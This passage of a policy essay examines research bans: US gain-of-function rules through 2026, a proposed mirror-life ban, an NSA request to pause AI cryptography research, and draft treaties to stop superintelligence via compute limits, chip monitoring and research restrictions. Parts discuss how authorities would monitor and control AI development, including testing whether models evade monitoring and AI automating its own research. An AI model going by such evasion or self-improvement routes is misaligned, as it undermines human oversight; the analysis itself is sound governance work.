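Iraq is a better test of what inspectors can achieve. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations gave its inspectors powers far beyond those in any treaty. Iraqi officials said that their Al Hakam plant made animal feed, but the inspectors eventually found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents for weapons, and it revealed more after a senior official defected the following month. So intrusive inspection can work, but in Iraq it took four years, and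 the country had just lost a war when it began.

Joy wrote in 2000 that work on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention would help with newer technologies. At the time, governments were negotiating a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose trade secrets and defensive research. Drug companies had also opposed routine visits. Since then, members have relied on annual reports about their own activities, which many do not submit.

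The convention itself has hindered civilian biology very little, unsurprisingly, since nobody enforces it in the laboratory. National laws have hindered it more. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress tightened the rules on a list of dangerous germs and toxins, requiring background checks and registration for people who handle them. In 2010 Elizabeth Casman and her colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws. More scientists were publishing afterwards, but each million dollars of funding produced only between a fifth and a half as many papers. The laws may not explain the whole drop, because funding rose very quickly in the same years and some of it would have been wasted under any rules.

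### What counts as a dangerous experiment

Neither convention specifies whether a university may carry out a particular experiment on a flu virus. The United States has tried to answer that question since 2011. That year, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, scientists announced they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work until January 2013. People came to call such experiments *gain-of-function* research, because they give a pathogen a new ability.

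In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped paying for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause halted about 20 projects. Virologists objected that it had also stopped work on adapting MERS to mice, which they needed to test drugs and vaccines. Officials let roughly half the projects resume over the next three years.

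The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of projects before they were funded. Klotz and Koblentz thought the principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. Reviewers examined only three or four projects in the first five years, which reassured some scientists that the rule was narrow and convinced others that it was missing projects that needed review.

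COVID-19 made the second group much larger. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) connects the next set of rules to the pandemic and to American funding of bat virus research in Wuhan. The rules would require special review for more experiments than before, but for fewer than a proposal from the previous year that had alarmed many scientists. The drafters wrote about "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" instead of "gain of function", a phrase the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes as somewhat vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter control of this research, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, and gave it an A minus.

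Universities were due to start applying that policy on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The replacement took more than a year. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts thought the order was so vague that it could curtail low-risk studies with high potential benefits, though Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

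The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then searched its grants for work that fitted the order. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the next pandemic. Some antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen also had to stop. This is good evidence that the scope expanded, because the search affected twice as many projects as the 2014 pause, and many of them seem far from the danger that started the argument.

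The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced the rules of 2012 to 2024. It withdraws federal money from research on any biological agent that could have serious consequences for society and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
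3. making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research. Earlier rules mostly required extra review.

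| Year | What the rule covered | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Funding stopped, with exceptions |
| 2017 | Any pathogen made more likely to cause a pandemic | Special review before funding |
| 2024 | The same danger, defined more broadly, and a longer list of agents | Review by universities and funders |
| 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" | Funding suspended until a new policy |
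| 2026 | Any biological agent, if one of seven outcomes could cause serious harm | Funding prohibited, with review of borderline cases |

The definition grew a great deal over those twelve years, but not steadily. Officials ended the 2014 pause, and the 2024 policy was narrower than the proposal before it. The ban is still a condition of funding, so a company that uses its own money can legally do research that a university cannot. That may change, because the government has asked a working group to consider rules for private research.

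Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. A definition by consequences covers germs that nobody thought to list, but it is harder to check than a list because somebody has to predict the result of an experiment before anyone has done it. A study of how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a new drug could easily fit the third outcome, and whether the government forbids it depends on what officials mean by serious consequences.

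The policy deals with this uncertainty by requiring every institution that receives federal money for the life sciences to compare all its research in the field with the definition, including work that someone else funds. The lead scientist on each federal proposal has to sign a statement on whether the work meets the definition. An independent body reviews borderline cases, normally within 90 days, and may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare their work harmless. Researchers who realise that their work may meet the definition have to stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to notice can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

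The government therefore supervises an entire field to find perhaps a few dozen dangerous experiments, as Joy's rule would predict. The supervision is mostly paperwork, which is a small burden for a typical plant biologist. The burden may be much greater near the boundary, where a scientist who misjudges an experiment could lose a laboratory and a cautious one will probably choose another subject. Huxiu quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, as saying the policy was intended to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease.

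Scientists can still design new forms of a pathogen on a computer, unless they work with a foreign institution on the government's list. They cannot use federal money to build a design that meets the definition. The policy also allows the development of essential medical products and an expedited review in emergencies. According to a footnote, a project's medical value should be weighed against its dangers, which is hard to reconcile with a flat prohibition.

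The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) said that shutting down such broadly defined research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he would rather invest in safer facilities and training. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries. These are predictions from people whose field would lose money, and nobody can yet name a vaccine that the policy prevented. But Lipsitch, who has no such interest in playing down the risks, was also uneasy. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he thought officials could apply the policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively.

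The treatment of extinct pathogens has changed the most. In 2005 Joy and Kurzweil objected only to publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. The 2024 policy gave the recreation of extinct pathogens the highest level of scrutiny, and the 2026 policy forbids federal funding for it if the result could do serious harm. A flat ban seems reasonable here, since few other experiments need a live 1918 virus and its release could be terrible.

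In August 2026, NIH also proposed extending its old recombinant DNA guidelines to every biological hazard and, in the same document, easing the rules for low-risk research (NIH, 2026).

### Mirror life, a ban before the capability exists

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. *Mirror life* would be an organism in which the handedness of all these molecules is reversed. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away, and that nobody should try to create one.

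Their reason was that living things defend themselves partly by recognising molecular shapes. People, animals and plants might be unable to fight off a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably leave it alone. If it spread in the wild, it might be impossible to remove.

The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to support work with that goal. They proposed no restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The Foresight Institute took the same approach to nanotechnology when it proposed to forbid replication in the wild and leave the rest of the field open. The mirror bacteria proposal is better evidence that researchers will accept such a rule, because several of the scientists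 had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

Researchers who met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 mostly agreed about the final step, making a mirror cell, but disagreed about the earlier ones. A mirror ribosome was the hardest case. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, and a mirror version could make large mirror proteins that are very expensive to produce today. It would also remove one of the obstacles to a mirror cell. The *Science* article had called for further discussion of such enabling technologies without settling which ones to restrict. Forbidding the ribosome would deprive drug developers of a useful tool, but permitting it would leave regulators with fewer steps at which to stop a reckless laboratory.

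Some biologists think it is too early for any ban because the danger is theoretical and nervous funders might avoid all mirror-related research. The condition for lifting the ban is also hard to meet, since the most direct evidence about a mirror bacterium would come from making one. Scientists can test how immune systems respond to separate mirror molecules, but a good result would not prove that the whole organism was safe.

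The 2026 American policy covers mirror life only in a footnote, which adds the creation of mirror organisms to the first prohibited outcome. The footnote doesn't mention mirror ribosomes, so reviewers will presumably have to decide whether they count as a borderline case. Huxiu notes that no government had passed a law against mirror-life research and that scientists were divided about a ban.

A ban on mirror life should be unusually easy to enforce now. Very few laboratories do anything resembling the forbidden work, so inspectors would have few innocent ones to rule out, and no company depends on mirror organisms for its income. Mirror medicines could change this. If hundreds of companies were making large mirror proteins in 2045, a secret attempt to build a cell would be much harder to detect. That is a reason to impose the ban early, while it would disrupt almost no existing work, and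 to expect that somebody will later want to change its limits.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Cryptographers protect bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that they believe nobody can solve in a reasonable time. They gain confidence in a method by trying to break it and failing. An attacker does the same work but hopes to succeed, and an inspector could not tell from the mathematics which of them had written it. Joy's rule is therefore hardest to apply in cryptography.

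In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, and the company published both. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better because engineers were then choosing "post-quantum" methods, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Public attempts to break the candidates would show which ones deserved trust.

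Later discoveries did affect systems in use. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government secrets, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this when Faisal wrote.

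Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the new American post-quantum standards, and that they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They announced no pause and defended their testing as a way to give defenders time to act, but they were withholding their methods, restricting access to the findings, and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography.

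VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Officials feared that China might steal the work. He also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, which he compared to "a secret regulatory regime". He thought the officials were being sensible. Fox 13's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reported that on 8 December the agency denied slowing AI. The agency could have asked for a pause in one line of research without slowing the rest, so both accounts may be true.

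Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposed slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that companies should be careful about how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, and welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. But she argued that modern cryptography is strong because people have openly attacked it for decades. She also thought nobody could assume that mathematical discoveries would stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would hold back the researchers who obeyed it but not their adversaries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in the field's growth, though her reasoning does not depend on it.

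Her point about adversaries would be much weaker under a single world authority, which would have no foreign rivals. It would still have some force, because the work requires only a capable model and enough computing power, not rare materials. The authority would also struggle to define what it had forbidden. The models found these weaknesses because they were good at mathematics, so a company that tests a new model on hard mathematical problems may find another by accident. The US government faced a milder version of this problem in the 1990s, when it tried to control the export of encryption software that anyone could copy.

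A ban on research can also keep mirror bacteria from ever existing, because somebody would have to create them. In cryptography, however, a cipher's weaknesses exist whether or not anybody looks for them, as the companies pointed out, so banning the search leaves everyone exposed to the first person who breaks the rule.

A short pause is easier to defend than a ban here, because people already have a remedy. Once banks, hospitals and governments have moved to the new encryption standards, weaknesses in the old ones will matter much less, and most of the reason for the pause will be gone. Some of it will remain, because a spy who recorded encrypted messages in 2026 could still read them years later. The pause would also have to allow research on attacks against the new standards, because people are about to rely on them.

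## What a ban on superintelligence would also have to restrict

Nobody has a remedy for a superintelligence that people cannot control, so many of those who fear one want to stop anyone from building it. The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

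The signatories want the prohibition to last until most scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, they include five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. In the organisers' own polling, reported in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64 per cent of people agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. The statement does not describe any enforcement, so the poll is weak evidence of which restrictions people would accept.

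This is nominally a targeted ban. The statement begins by saying that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", and in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* the institute hopes that such tools will help solve humanity's most pressing problems. Its campaigners did not explain how an authority could stop superintelligence without also restricting these tools.

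A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed answer, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty has fifteen articles, and a commentary explains the reason for nearly every restriction, so we can see why the ban extends beyond superintelligence itself.

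### From a training limit to a research ban

The draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector can wait to observe that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system could do, but nobody can confidently predict this before the system exists. They settle for training compute, which inspectors can count, and the other restrictions follow from that choice:

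1. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. This is slightly below the level of some leading models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins and because better algorithms will make models of any given size more capable.
2. Anyone who wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs permission. The developer has to show inspectors the code and the data, and may use only techniques from an approved list. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.
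3. Owners of existing models may train them further, but only with up to 10^23 operations. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24, and anyone could download many of them. Governments cannot recall those copies, but they can try to prevent large improvements.
4. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Otherwise a developer could ignore the training limits in secret.
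5. Inspectors track new AI chips from the factory onwards, and the governing council may cap the number made each year, so that no country can stockpile enough to race ahead after leaving the agreement.
6. Inspectors check whether the chips in declared sites are running old models or training new ones. If they cannot tell, the owner has to switch the chips off.
7. Researchers may not look for ways to get more capability from the same compute, because that would defeat all the limits above.
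8. Governments keep track of the people who know how to do such research.

The figure of 16 chips comes from a calculation of training time. Running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore stray into the monitored range, but reaching the forbidden range would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists owned that many.

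The chip rule covers far more than AI companies. The draft includes "every supercomputer" among its examples of clusters that need monitoring, so inspectors would also visit weather forecasters and physicists. The treaty's technical body could also limit how fast chips exchange data, since training requires much faster connections than running a finished model. Many climate simulations need fast connections too. Inspectors could presumably exempt them, but would first have to verify that the computers were running climate simulations.

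Scher and colleagues would let the technical body approve training runs above the limit for narrow AI, for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10^21 operations to train and would not have needed approval. Evo 2, a model of DNA from 2025, has 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 9 trillion letters of genetic code. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each unit of data, which gives about 2 × 10^24 operations, or twice the limit. Its developers would have had to apply for an exemption, which they would probably have received.

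### What Article VIII forbids

Article VIII restricts research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites that inspectors do not monitor, advances in making "AI-relevant" chips, and designs for faster or more efficient AI chips. More efficient chips are a problem because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

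Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope the damage outside AI will be negligible, even if the rules within AI have to be fairly broad.

The rule on making chips is the hardest to reconcile with that hope. Factories use the same advanced processes for AI chips and phone processors, so a method of making smaller transistors would improve both. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can easily tell the finished chips apart, for example by the large, fast memory attached to an AI chip. That is a good reason to think monitoring the factories would do little harm, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to improve the process itself. If regulators read "AI-relevant" broadly, they would come close to the freeze on faster chips that Berglas once proposed, and even the computers hospitals buy might stop getting faster.

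Article VIII would also let the authority restrict other routes to superintelligence if they began to look promising, though machine learning is the urgent target today. One of the drafters' examples is connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells, which neuroscientists do mainly to understand brains and their diseases. Restricting it would extend a rule about computing into a different science, for the same reason that led the authority to restrict algorithms.

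The draft limits such extensions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training limits, the size of permitted clusters or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. If there were a sole world authority, no second government could veto its changes. It could drop some of the treaty's other provisions, such as export controls against countries that had not joined, but it would still need most of the eight restrictions, because their main purpose is to prevent secret projects.

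### How quickly the limits would shrink

Scher and colleagues justify the research ban on the grounds that algorithms become roughly three times more efficient each year, which would force the authority to keep lowering its compute limits. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the limit has to fall by a factor of *R* within ln *R* / ln *g* years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) gives a later and higher estimate, an improvement of about sixfold a year. But progress could be slower for someone with only a few chips, because many innovations help mainly in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures, in which one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient.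 The table therefore includes an assumed slower rate of 1.5-fold a year.

| Change needed to keep the same protection | At 1.5-fold a year | At threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored clusters shrink from 16 H100s to one | 6.8 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Unmonitored clusters shrink to a fifth of an H100 | 10.8 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |
| The ban on training falls from 10^24 to 10^22 operations | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

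A top gaming card has roughly a fifth of the power of an H100. At the threefold rate, the authority would therefore have to start watching gamers after about four years, or accept that they could do what required a $500,000 cluster at the start. By then it would also have to ban training runs that the original agreement only monitored.

Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. But in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, three of the same researchers, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), list limits on sales of personal computers and gaming chips, with compulsory monitoring of some hardware, among the possible tools. They hope that consumer computers could be exempt, unless dangerous models have already spread or algorithms have improved too much.

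The calculation supports Hanson's prediction that monitoring would keep expanding, but only if algorithms keep improving. The drafters included the research ban to try to stop that improvement.

### Whether a research ban could stop the trend

The ban would have to be very effective. Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to last for decades. Suppose the authority would lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to one, but no further, and wants this to suffice for 20 years. The compute needed for a given capability could then fall by a factor of at most 1.15 a year, instead of a factor of three. On a logarithmic scale, the ban would have to eliminate about seven-eighths of the usual progress.

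A single discovery could undermine this plan. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery of that size, someone with three chips could do more than someone with 16 could before. The authority might have no warning, because a secret group would have good reason not to publish.

Their argument that the ban could work is mainly about the people who do the research. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to building the most advanced models. Article IX would require each government to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish forbidden work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. The draft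 also offers protection and asylum to people who report violations.

Most researchers want a legal job, a salary and colleagues who read their papers. If governments stopped funding and publishing superintelligence research, progress would probably slow a great deal, even without good inspectors. Sandberg found that drug laws discouraged scientists far more than criminals, which suggests the same.

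But the next discovery might come from someone outside the group that matters today. Peter Barnett's earlier count suggests that about half of the major innovations in language models needed no more than eight H100s, which the draft would allow anyone to own without monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. An authority could interview a few hundred people every month, but hardly 70,000.

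The exemption for applied research creates another loophole. The engineers who invented the transformer were working on machine translation, which regulators would probably have classed as a specific application. It became clear only later that the same design could support general-purpose AI, so an inspector in 2017 would have had little reason to stop the project. To catch the next such case, the authority would have to review improvements to any large neural network, including those for medicine and weather that the drafters want to leave alone.

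The research ban would probably slow the trend considerably, but there is little reason to expect it to eliminate seven-eighths of progress for 20 years. If it only halved the rate on a logarithmic scale, from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year, the unmonitored cluster would shrink to one chip in about five years. The authority would have restricted a science to gain two and a half years.

### What Anthropic's disclosure means for compute limits

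On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, gave the figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. He argued that training compute had become an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

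This is a problem for limits set near the top of the range. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below its threshold. The draft treaty's limit is a hundred times lower and would have stopped any model that needed more than 10^24 operations. This leaves more margin, but it also forbids models that few people consider dangerous. Lowering a limit tenfold keeps it effective for about 2.1 more years at the threefold rate and 1.3 more years at the sixfold rate, so an authority cannot easily set a limit that is both narrow and durable.

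The disclosure also affects how hard a secret project would be to find. Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, about 3,200 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips without much trouble, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the number of chips needed would fall below 100 in a little over three years, or in about two years at the sixfold rate.

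These figures are only a rough guide. A secret group would need Anthropic's methods as well as the chips, and developers use a lot of computing power on experiments before the final run. But Kaplan gave 10^26 as an upper limit, and some of the models needed much less.

The next day, in the online discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another participant thought it would make secret projects easier, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depended on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan had described only most of the year's models, and Nesov guessed that the strongest had taken about 3 × 10^26 operations. Even with algorithms three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match them. His reply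 is reasonable for an agreement that begins soon, but the margin he describes would last only a few years unless research slowed down.

Pachocki had proposed a different measure, *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, before developers use reinforcement learning to improve its skills. He suggested that companies agree on limits for this and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

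A limit based on pretraining loss alone would miss gains from reinforcement learning, which can raise a model's abilities without changing its loss. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone might lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, with new safety risks. Scher and colleagues avoid this gap by counting reinforcement learning as training.

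Anthropic would rather combine tests of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI is done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to a company's internal processes. This system could allow harmless models of any size, so it should block less harmless work than a limit on compute. But it would also let a company train a dangerous model before anyone tested it, which Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

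The tests are becoming less dependable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic would also benefit from a rule that lets it keep training. But nobody has yet found a measure that is both precise and easy to check, which leaves a poor choice between a crude limit that inspectors can check and a precise one that they cannot.

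### Aguirre's line between tools and agents

Anthony Aguirre, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, published a plan in 2025 called *Keep the Future Human*. According to Barnett and colleagues, it would prevent the development of AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose, but permit AI that lacks at least one of these traits. AlphaFold would count as a tool because it is far better than any person at its task but can do little else. A self-driving car would also count, because it acts by itself but only on roads. Developers would face greater legal liability as their systems combined more autonomy, generality and intelligence.

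Aguirre's proposal is closer to what the signatories of the 2025 statement asked for, and it would leave science much freer. Its suggested limit on training is 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty. Evo 2 would be legal without an exemption, and so would almost every model that scientists now use.

| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| What they want to prevent | Superintelligence and general progress towards it | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once |
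| Limit on training | 10^24 operations | 10^27 operations |
| Main supporting measures | Monitored chips and a ban on some research | Controls built into chips, and strict liability |
| More likely mistake | Stopping harmless models | Allowing dangerous ones |

Kaplan's disclosure is a more serious problem for Aguirre's limit. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a tenth of the compute he would allow, yet they are general-purpose systems that can work on their own for hours. The limit would not have stopped them, so his plan would have to rely on liability and judging how autonomous a system is.

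That judgement is difficult because autonomy does not depend only on the model. Without changing the model, a company can connect a chatbot that answers questions to a web browser and a bank account, and let it work without further instructions. To keep the tool legal and the agent illegal, an authority would have to examine how companies and their customers use the model. Aguirre's plan would restrict fewer kinds of research, but his regulators might therefore need to know more about ordinary businesses.

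Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler alternative to both plans, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Like Berglas's ban on faster chips, it would be easy to check, and governments might not need to restrict research. But companies could not replace worn-out chips, so existing services would also gradually shrink. Scher and colleagues considered a similar ban and preferred monitoring because they thought the chips' benefits were worth keeping.

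### What other sciences would lose

Many other sciences now use AI as a tool, so a ban on general progress in AI could also hold back research far outside computing. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, or about a sixth of a 45-hour week.

Not all of this would be lost under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, because existing models would stay in use. Companies could keep running them, replace old chips and add a modest number of new ones. Scientists would therefore keep the seven hours that existing models save them and lose only what later models would have added. If those models would have saved another seven hours within a few years, each scientist would lose about a sixth of a working week.

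Even that may overstate the loss in laboratory sciences. In the same survey, 41 per cent of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. A biologist who already has more ideas than she can test gains little from a model that produces more. Better models might help design or run the experiments, but the need for freezers, animals and patients would still limit testing.

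Mathematicians have no such bottleneck, and they would probably lose more. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. If the draft treaty had taken effect when it appeared in November 2025, nobody could have trained that model. Mathematicians would have solved some of the problems anyway, but surely not hundreds of them in one year.

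The exemption for narrow AI would not have protected much of this work. In November 2026 three computer scientists published a faster method of finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The model was GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose system that anyone can use. Somebody might be able to build a model that only does mathematics, but the skills that make a model good at proofs also make it good at designing algorithms, including those for training AI.

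A ban that began at the end of 2026 would give up much less of the progress already made, because models like these would count as existing ones. But Scher and colleagues argue against waiting, because by then more chips would be in circulation and a model might already be dangerous to run. In 2025 they thought inspectors could mostly ignore what people did with existing models, since these did not seem capable enough to help much in building a superintelligence.

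That assumption has become harder to defend because AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If people can ask a legal model to invent a better training algorithm, a ban on human research will not be enough. Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers could instruct their models to refuse such requests, but this would not work for models people had already downloaded and could modify.

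An authority would then have to supervise the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that supervising use is much harder, because inspectors can detect a large training run from the way chips exchange data, but a request to improve a training algorithm looks much like any other programming question. Companies already screen conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, so the authority could require a similar filter for AI research. The filter would have to examine the work of every mathematician and programmer who used a powerful model, and it would sometimes block useful work by mistake. A ban that started in 2025 would have prevented many of the discoveries of 2026, but most users could have kept their conversations private.

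## Whether a sole world authority would narrow or lift a ban

A ban that starts out too wide does much less harm if the people in charge later narrow it. Governments have loosened some research restrictions within a few years and kept others for decades. Their reasons for loosening restrictions matter because a sole world authority might not face all the pressures that made governments change course.

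### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that became law

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett distinguishes moratoria that soon ended from those that became indefinite bans. His examples of those that ended are the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, the 2014 pause on some American pathogen experiments, and a partial halt to genetic screening that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) imposed in 2013. His examples of those that became law are the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests, which led to the 1963 treaty, and the bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing.

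Some cases don't fit neatly into either group. The 1958 halt to nuclear testing collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed tests in 1961, before anyone signed the treaty. The pathogen pause ended in 2017, but the US government withdrew funding from a wider range of experiments in 2026. Because a moratorium can end and then return in a stricter form, examining a few cases in detail is more useful than counting them.

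### How biologists relaxed their own rules

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Much of this work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and the group feared that foreign genes might make it resist antibiotics, produce toxins or cause cancer. Some scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

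The following February about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how they agreed to go ahead with safeguards, with only four or five people voting against the final statement. One was James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium and now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions.

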